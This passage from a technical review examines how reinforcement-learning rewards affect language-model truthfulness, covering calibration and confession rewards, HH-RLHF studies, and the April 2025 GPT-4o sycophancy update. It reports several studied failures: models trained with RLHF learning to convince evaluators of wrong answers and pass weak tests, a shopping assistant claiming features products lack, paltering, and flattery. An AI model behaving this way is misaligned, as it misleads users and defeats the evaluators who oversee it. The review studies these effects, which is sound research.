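PPO raised precision on "known" questions by 0.33 points on average in the reproduction, which covered about a fifth of a full pass through the data. The published gain was 1.20 points without the retrieval stage and about 10 points with it. Even by the published figures, most of FAITH's improvement came from retrieving evidence, and the reward for matching the knowledge state contributed little.

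### Rewarding calibrated confidence

A fixed threshold suits some users better than others, and changing it means training again. The alternative is to have the model answer every question and state how likely the answer is to be correct. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train for this with a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). With y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a false one, and q the stated confidence from 0 to 1, the reward is

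y − (q − y)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts. A correct answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, and one with a confidence of 0.5 earns 0.75. A false answer with a confidence of 0.9 loses 0.81, and one with a confidence of 0 loses nothing.

For an answer that is right with probability p, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p. That maximum is p², so the policy also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. Damani and colleagues prove that the same holds for other scoring rules if their penalties are bounded and the weight on correctness is large enough. Without the correctness term, the policy could earn the top score by giving an answer it knows to be false and stating a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues note that earlier methods with only a calibration reward have this flaw. A logarithmic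 penalty has the same flaw even with the correctness term. With equal weights, an answer with p = 0.5 and an honest confidence has an expected reward of −0.19, compared with 0 for a deliberately false answer with a confidence of 0.

One drawback of RLCR is that its expected reward, p², rises slowly when p is small. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. Under an accuracy reward both steps add 0.1, so RLCR gives a weaker incentive to improve on hard questions.

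Damani and colleagues used GRPO to train the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. In the results below, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. AUROC (also called AUC) measures how well stated confidence separates correct from false answers, and 0.5 is chance level.

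| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | Six other sets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy reward and separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained on accuracy alone apparently claimed nearly full confidence in every answer, since its calibration error matches its share of wrong answers on both tests and its AUROC is 0.50. RLCR corrected most of this overconfidence on HotpotQA, while accuracy fell by 0.9 points, which may be noise. In a similar experiment on mathematics problems, RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy was 72.7%, compared with 72.9% for the accuracy reward.

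The comparison is somewhat unfair to the accuracy reward, because the model trained with it never practised stating a confidence. Prompting that model to analyse its uncertainty first reduced its error on HotpotQA only slightly, to 0.34. RLCR without the analysis had an error of 0.09, so most of the gain came from the reward. The separate confidence model did nearly as well as RLCR on HotpotQA without any change to the reward. RLCR's main advantage over it is on unfamiliar questions, where RLCR's confidence better distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

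On those questions, though, stated confidence and accuracy still differ by about 21 points. Damani and colleagues also found that the model may give high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question when asked it repeatedly. A developer could have the model abstain below a chosen level of stated confidence and change that level without new training, but on unfamiliar topics the level would not reliably indicate how accurate the answers are.

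Wei and colleagues object that even a perfectly calibrated model will make false statements if it always answers. "Collins walked on the Moon, 20% confident" may be honest, but it misinforms a user who ignores the number.

The confidence reward in *ReFIne* is nearly the same as FAITH's, but Sun and colleagues took two precautions against overconfidence. Discarding all wrong solutions from their supervised data had raised its confidence scores, so they lowered some of them to give the model examples of low confidence. For reinforcement learning, they drew 1,400 of their 2,000 problems from ones an untrained model had failed. Both steps give the reward some expressions of doubt to reinforce, which FAITH probably lacked.

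### Scoring an admission separately

In December 2025, OpenAI published a method for training a model to admit errors in an answer it has already given. The model writes a separate confession, which is scored for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer.

Scoring honesty separately from the answer removes an incentive to conceal mistakes. Suppose a false answer fools the judge and earns a reward of 1, and admitting the error would reduce this to 0. Under a single reward, the policy does better by staying silent unless the admission itself earns more than 1. If honesty has its own score, the answer keeps its 1 either way, so any positive score for admitting the error makes the admission worthwhile.

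Rewarding the confession separately from the answer also limits how much confessions can improve truthfulness. Admitting a false claim doesn't lower the answer's reward, so the policy has no direct reason to leave the claim out, and a user who reads only the answer is still misled. The confession's judge must also be able to tell an honest confession from one that is merely plausible, or the policy can learn to confess to whatever the judge expects.

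## Models trained on general preferences, in experiments and in use

Preference datasets such as HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena record only which of two answers a person liked better. A model trained on them has no separate reward for accuracy or for admitting ignorance, so truthfulness is rewarded only as far as it affects people's choices. Several studies measure truthfulness before and after such training. They are weaker evidence about the reward's effect than an ablation, because the trained model usually also differs from the untrained one in its supervised examples and answering habits.

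### Opposite results with HH-RLHF

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained four small pretrained models on about 100,000 examples from HH-RLHF: three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama 7B. They first fine-tuned each model to imitate the preferred answers, which a language model had written. They then trained one copy of each fine-tuned model with PPO and another with DPO. The reward model for PPO identified the preferred answer in 69% of held-out pairs.

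To measure truthfulness, they showed the models each TruthfulQA question with four or five options and asked them to repeat the correct one. Accuracy fell by an average of 25% across all models and both algorithms. This is a relative change, like the 31% improvement they report on an ethics test, where the error rate fell from 56.8% to about 39%. A drop in accuracy from 40% to 30% would count as 25%, as would a drop from 28% to 21%, and 21% is about what a model would score by guessing. Most of the fall happened in the supervised stage, before the models had learned anything from comparisons between answers.

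The supervised stage could have lowered the score in two ways. Lin and colleagues' pilot study for FLAME suggests that imitating answers with unfamiliar facts teaches a model to assert things it does not know. Training on conversations may also have made these small models worse at choosing from a list. Before that training, they repeated one of the options in 92% to 100% of cases. If that share dropped, accuracy would drop too, even if the models had learned no new misconceptions. One example answer in the appendix gives the number of the true option but the text of a false one, which makes it hard to grade as right or wrong.

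Two of the paper's other tests also suggest that the models' answering habits changed. Their rate of agreement with stereotypes about social groups rose from below 0.4 to above 0.8, and they became better at recognising wrong actions on the ethics test. Saying "yes" more often would produce both results, because "yes" is always the bad answer on the stereotype test and always the good one on the ethics test, which contains only wrong actions. Li and colleagues suggest that sycophancy explains the rise in agreement with stereotypes, but they treat the ethics result as a real improvement.

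They expect similar trends in larger models, but their results are weak evidence for this. The learning rate in the supervised stage was fifty times lower for the two largest models than for the smallest, so the results mix the effect of model size with that of training strength.

Wang and colleagues got a result with the opposite sign when they trained a baseline for HelpSteer. They started from Llama 2 70B after supervised training on Open Assistant conversations, and used a reward model with 13 billion parameters for PPO:

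| Training after the supervised stage | TruthfulQA MC2 | MT-Bench | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4930 | 6.29 | 604 |
| PPO on HH-RLHF | 0.5042 | 7.21 | 832 |
| DPO on HH-RLHF | 0.5021 | 6.94 | 788 |
| DPO on Open Assistant | 0.5022 | 6.98 | 835 |

PPO on HH-RLHF raised the TruthfulQA score by 1.1 points, too little to distinguish from noise with 817 questions. The two DPO runs raised it by nearly as much, but all three gains depend on the same supervised model, so they are not independent evidence. The gain in MT-Bench is much clearer. By these measures, training on general preferences made the model more helpful without making it noticeably less truthful.

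The studies probably disagree mostly because they measure from different starting points. Li and colleagues counted the supervised stage as part of RLHF, and most of the drop in truthfulness they found came from that stage. Wang and colleagues measured the change only from the end of the supervised stage. Ivison and colleagues also started from a supervised model, and DPO on HH-RLHF raised its truthfulness score. Wang and colleagues' supervised stage could still have lowered truthfulness, since they did not compare the supervised model with the pretrained one.

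The studies also use different tests and model sizes. MC2 does not require the model to write anything, so a model that has become worse at repeating options would not score lower for that reason. A 70-billion-parameter model is less likely to lose this ability than one with 1.4 billion. Running both tests on one model after each of the three stages would show how much each of these factors contributes. This matters because changing the reward attributes would not prevent a loss caused by supervised examples, which calls for better examples.

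### Wrong answers that convince people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used about 150 hours of human evaluation to test whether a model's own arguments mislead the people who read them, which multiple-choice scores cannot measure. In the reading task, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. In the programming task, it had to solve an algorithmic problem in Python. The models had about 7 billion parameters and had already learned the tasks from examples before PPO training began.

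The researchers used three rewards. For the reading task, one reward model imitated people's judgements of whether an argued answer was correct, and another learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena. Each programming problem had 34 tests on average, and a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest. The researchers intended this to imitate human checking, because evaluators in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two evaluators' verdicts.

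Then 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Readers had 3 minutes per question and programmers had 10. All figures are percentages, except for the rise in approval, which is in percentage points:

| Task | Reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' errors, before | Evaluators' errors, after | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
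|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Judged correctness | 6.0 | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Reading | General preferences | 9.4 | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming | Two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The models became hardly any better at the tasks, but evaluators approved their outputs more often. If the share of correct outputs stayed exactly the same, the table implies that most of the extra approvals went to wrong answers. With general preferences, wrong answers accounted for about 8.4 points of the 9.4-point increase, and in programming they accounted for practically all of it. With judged correctness, approvals of wrong answers rose by about 11 points, while approvals of right answers fell by about 5.

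The study comes closest to comparing attributes with its two reading rewards, one for judged correctness and one for general preference. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 points under both. Rewarding "correctness" therefore offers little protection if labelers can be persuaded that a wrong answer is right. These labelers had no time limit, so time pressure does not explain the result.

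In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, using the true answers and the full set of tests. The models got better at the tasks, and their mistakes misled evaluators far less often. This control shows that the harm came from flaws in the reward and not from PPO itself, which a before-and-after comparison could not establish.

The researchers also checked whether a few gullible or lazy evaluators could explain the results. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after the model was trained, depending on the task and reward. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. One wrong program from the trained model passed every test its evaluator wrote, but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's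 tests, but failed the evaluator's first test.

The reading result depends on a demanding set-up. Evaluators had three minutes and passages of about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in that time, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Even before the model was trained with PPO, their judgments were little better than chance. The untrained model's arguments were often easy to dismiss, for example because they began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. PPO probably taught the model, in part, just to write consistently, which also removed a useful sign of error. Evaluators with more time would presumably make fewer mistakes. Wen and colleagues did not test whether separate scores for several qualities would be harder to exploit.

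### Claims made without regard to the truth

A model can also mislead people about facts it has been given. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, examined a shopping assistant that has access to a table of product features, while the customer sees only prices. They define bullshit, following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, as speech produced with indifference to its truth. Their models came from an earlier project, *RLHS* (2025), and had been trained with RLHF on customers' immediate satisfaction.

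For each of 1,200 shopping scenarios, the researchers made three versions, in which the cheapest product had the feature that the customer wanted, lacked it, or had no entry for it. They then counted how often the assistant claimed that the product had the feature. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Table entry for the feature | Claimed that it was there, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
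| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Missing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the table showed that a product lacked a feature, the trained assistant still told customers about two thirds of the time that the product had it. More than 80% of its answers got the top satisfaction rating, which Liang and colleagues report as a 48% increase. They also conclude that training increased deception more when the truth was unknown. The rate of deception did rise by more percentage points when the table had no entry for the feature (64, against 56 when the product lacked it), but it rose less relative to its starting level (about fourfold, against almost sixfold).

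To find out whether the model had lost track of the facts or merely stopped reporting them, the researchers also asked it about the features in multiple-choice form and took the probability of its answer as its belief. Their Bullshit Index compares these beliefs, p, with the claims that the model makes to customers, y, which are 1 or 0:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation of p and y|

Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 to four products having a feature. If it recommends the first two as having the feature, the index is 0.01. If it recommends the first and the last, its claims are uncorrelated with its beliefs and the index is 1. Recommending the last two also gives 0.01, because claims that consistently oppose the model's beliefs are still strongly correlated with them, but negatively. A low index therefore indicates honesty only if the correlation is positive.

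RLHF raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the model mostly still represented the facts correctly but no longer reliably stated them. If so, multiple-choice benchmarks detect this kind of damage poorly, because they measure something close to the model's beliefs. Wang and colleagues' baseline could then have made more false claims in conversation after RLHF, despite its small gain on MC2.

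Checking individual claims would also miss some of the damage. Liang and colleagues used the language model o3-mini to look for four kinds of misleading language, including *paltering*, the use of true statements to create a false impression. An example is praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk. Every claim in such an answer may be true, so its factual precision can be 100%. In the shopping scenarios, paltering rose by 57.8% and unverified claims by 55.6%. In a regression on how good customers' purchases were, the loss in utility associated with paltering also grew, from 0.49 to 0.89 units on the study's measure.

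These categories are much less reliable than the counts of false claims. People who labelled the same answers agreed only slightly more than they would by chance (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.03 and 0.18, where 1 is full agreement). The language model matched the majority's label in 70% to 90% of cases. It is much easier to judge whether an assistant said that a phone supports 5G, and the researchers knew the true answer because they had set it.

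The size of the effect probably depends on how closely the test resembles the training. On 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistants, the four kinds of misleading language rose by only 8% to 10%, and on political questions by 4% to 10%. A shop is also an extreme case, because customers rate the conversation before they can discover that a pleasant answer was false. *RLHS* instead showed evaluators a simulated outcome of the purchase before they rated the conversation. Customers then made better choices than with ordinary RLHF, and satisfaction stayed high. Evaluators still gave an overall judgement, so the result evidently depended on what they knew when they gave it, not just on how many qualities they scored.

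### Training for a warm tone

Friendliness is another quality that people may reward without meaning to affect accuracy. The best evidence of its effect on accuracy comes from supervised training, which used no preferences or reward, so it is only indirectly about RLHF. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in the tone of a close, supportive friend, telling it to keep every fact. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

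*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the final version, published in *Nature*, reports that the warm models made more errors than the originals on all four tests of written answers. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on questions about conspiracy theories and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase on these ordinary questions, adjusted for model and task, was 7.4 points, which is below the range of 10 to 30 points given in the abstract.

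The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness along with the question, and it was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." One warm model was asked a plain question about who had resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000. It apologised for an earlier mix-up that had not happened, then wrongly named John Swinney, who succeeded the leader who had resigned.

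Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations. The warm models gave shorter answers (734 characters on average, against 877), but adjusting for length only reduced the effect to 7.0 points. Four of the five models did about as well as before on the knowledge test MMLU, so they had not simply forgotten facts. The researchers also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations in a curt, neutral style, and their error rates changed by between −13 and +3 points.

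This last control also helps rule out mistakes in GPT-4o's first rewrite of the replies as the cause. According to the 2025 version, the researchers produced the curt replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so any such mistakes should be in both sets. Only training on the warm set increased errors. The two styles may still differ in more than warmth, as the *Nature* version acknowledges. The main analysis also leaves out refusals on three of the four tests, so some of the extra errors could come from questions that the original model declined and the warm one attempted.

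A system prompt asking for warmth also raised errors without fine-tuning, by up to 14 points on Qwen 32B and 12 on Llama 70B when the user stated a false belief, although the effect was less consistent. The researchers suspect that warm language and reluctance to contradict people go together in the text that models learn from. If so, the covariance rule implies that a reward for warmth would lower truthfulness unless another part of the reward opposed it. Their experiment makes this likely but doesn't test it, since a policy in RLHF could also learn from its own answers to be both warm and accurate.

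### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Evidence from models in public use is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues' comparison included Llama 2 70B Chat, which Meta had trained on 27,540 supervised examples and 1.4 million preference pairs, all private. It scored 0.5280 on TruthfulQA, higher than any model they had trained on open preference data, but 6.86 on MT-Bench, lower than all of them. The difference could come from Meta's preferences, its supervised examples or its training settings, and outsiders cannot repeat the training to find out which.

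The best-documented failure of a reward combination in use came with an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum, quotes the first, a brief one from 29 April. OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, and that the model therefore drifted towards answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

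In the second explanation, from 2 May, OpenAI said it had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, according to the passages in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. The company considers this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the changes weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

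An added signal can have this effect even if nobody lowers the weight of the old one. As an invented example, suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering one 2 points higher. If the primary reward has a weight of 1 and the ratings have a weight of 0.3, the candid answer leads by 0.4 points. If the weight of the ratings rises to 0.6, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. OpenAI's explanation is consistent with this arithmetic.

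Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's early assessment that, besides adding the new signal, the update changed memory and the freshness of the data, and that each change had looked beneficial individually but may have contributed to sycophancy in combination. An experiment that adds one change at a time can miss such a combined effect. If the candid answer leads the flattering one by 1 point and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.4, any one change leaves a lead of 0.6 and any two leave 0.2, but all three put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2.

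According to a news summary, *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI's offline evaluations did not detect the model's sycophancy. Expert testers had instructions to look at tone and style, but none explicitly about sycophancy. Some felt the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because users in A/B tests, which compare two versions on live traffic, had responded well.

The A/B tests were a poor safeguard because, like the new reward, they relied largely on whether users liked the answers. Similarly, Wen and colleagues found that approval rose while correctness did not. Informal testing was more independent of the reward, and it did produce a warning.

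Besides restoring the earlier version, OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it was refining its core training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, and building more guardrails to increase honesty and transparency. These are statements of intent, and OpenAI gave no figures for how much each measure helps.

Only OpenAI has the reward models, their weights and the internal test results, so outsiders cannot check its explanation. The company says only that the changes "may have played a part". It had good reason to find the actual cause, but also an interest in presenting the failure as one it understood and could fix. The accounts describe flattery and agreement but do not report a measured rise in false claims. They are useful mainly as an example of how a reward that seems reasonable can upset the balance of an existing combination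 of rewards, in this case on a model that, by OpenAI's count, had 500 million users a week.
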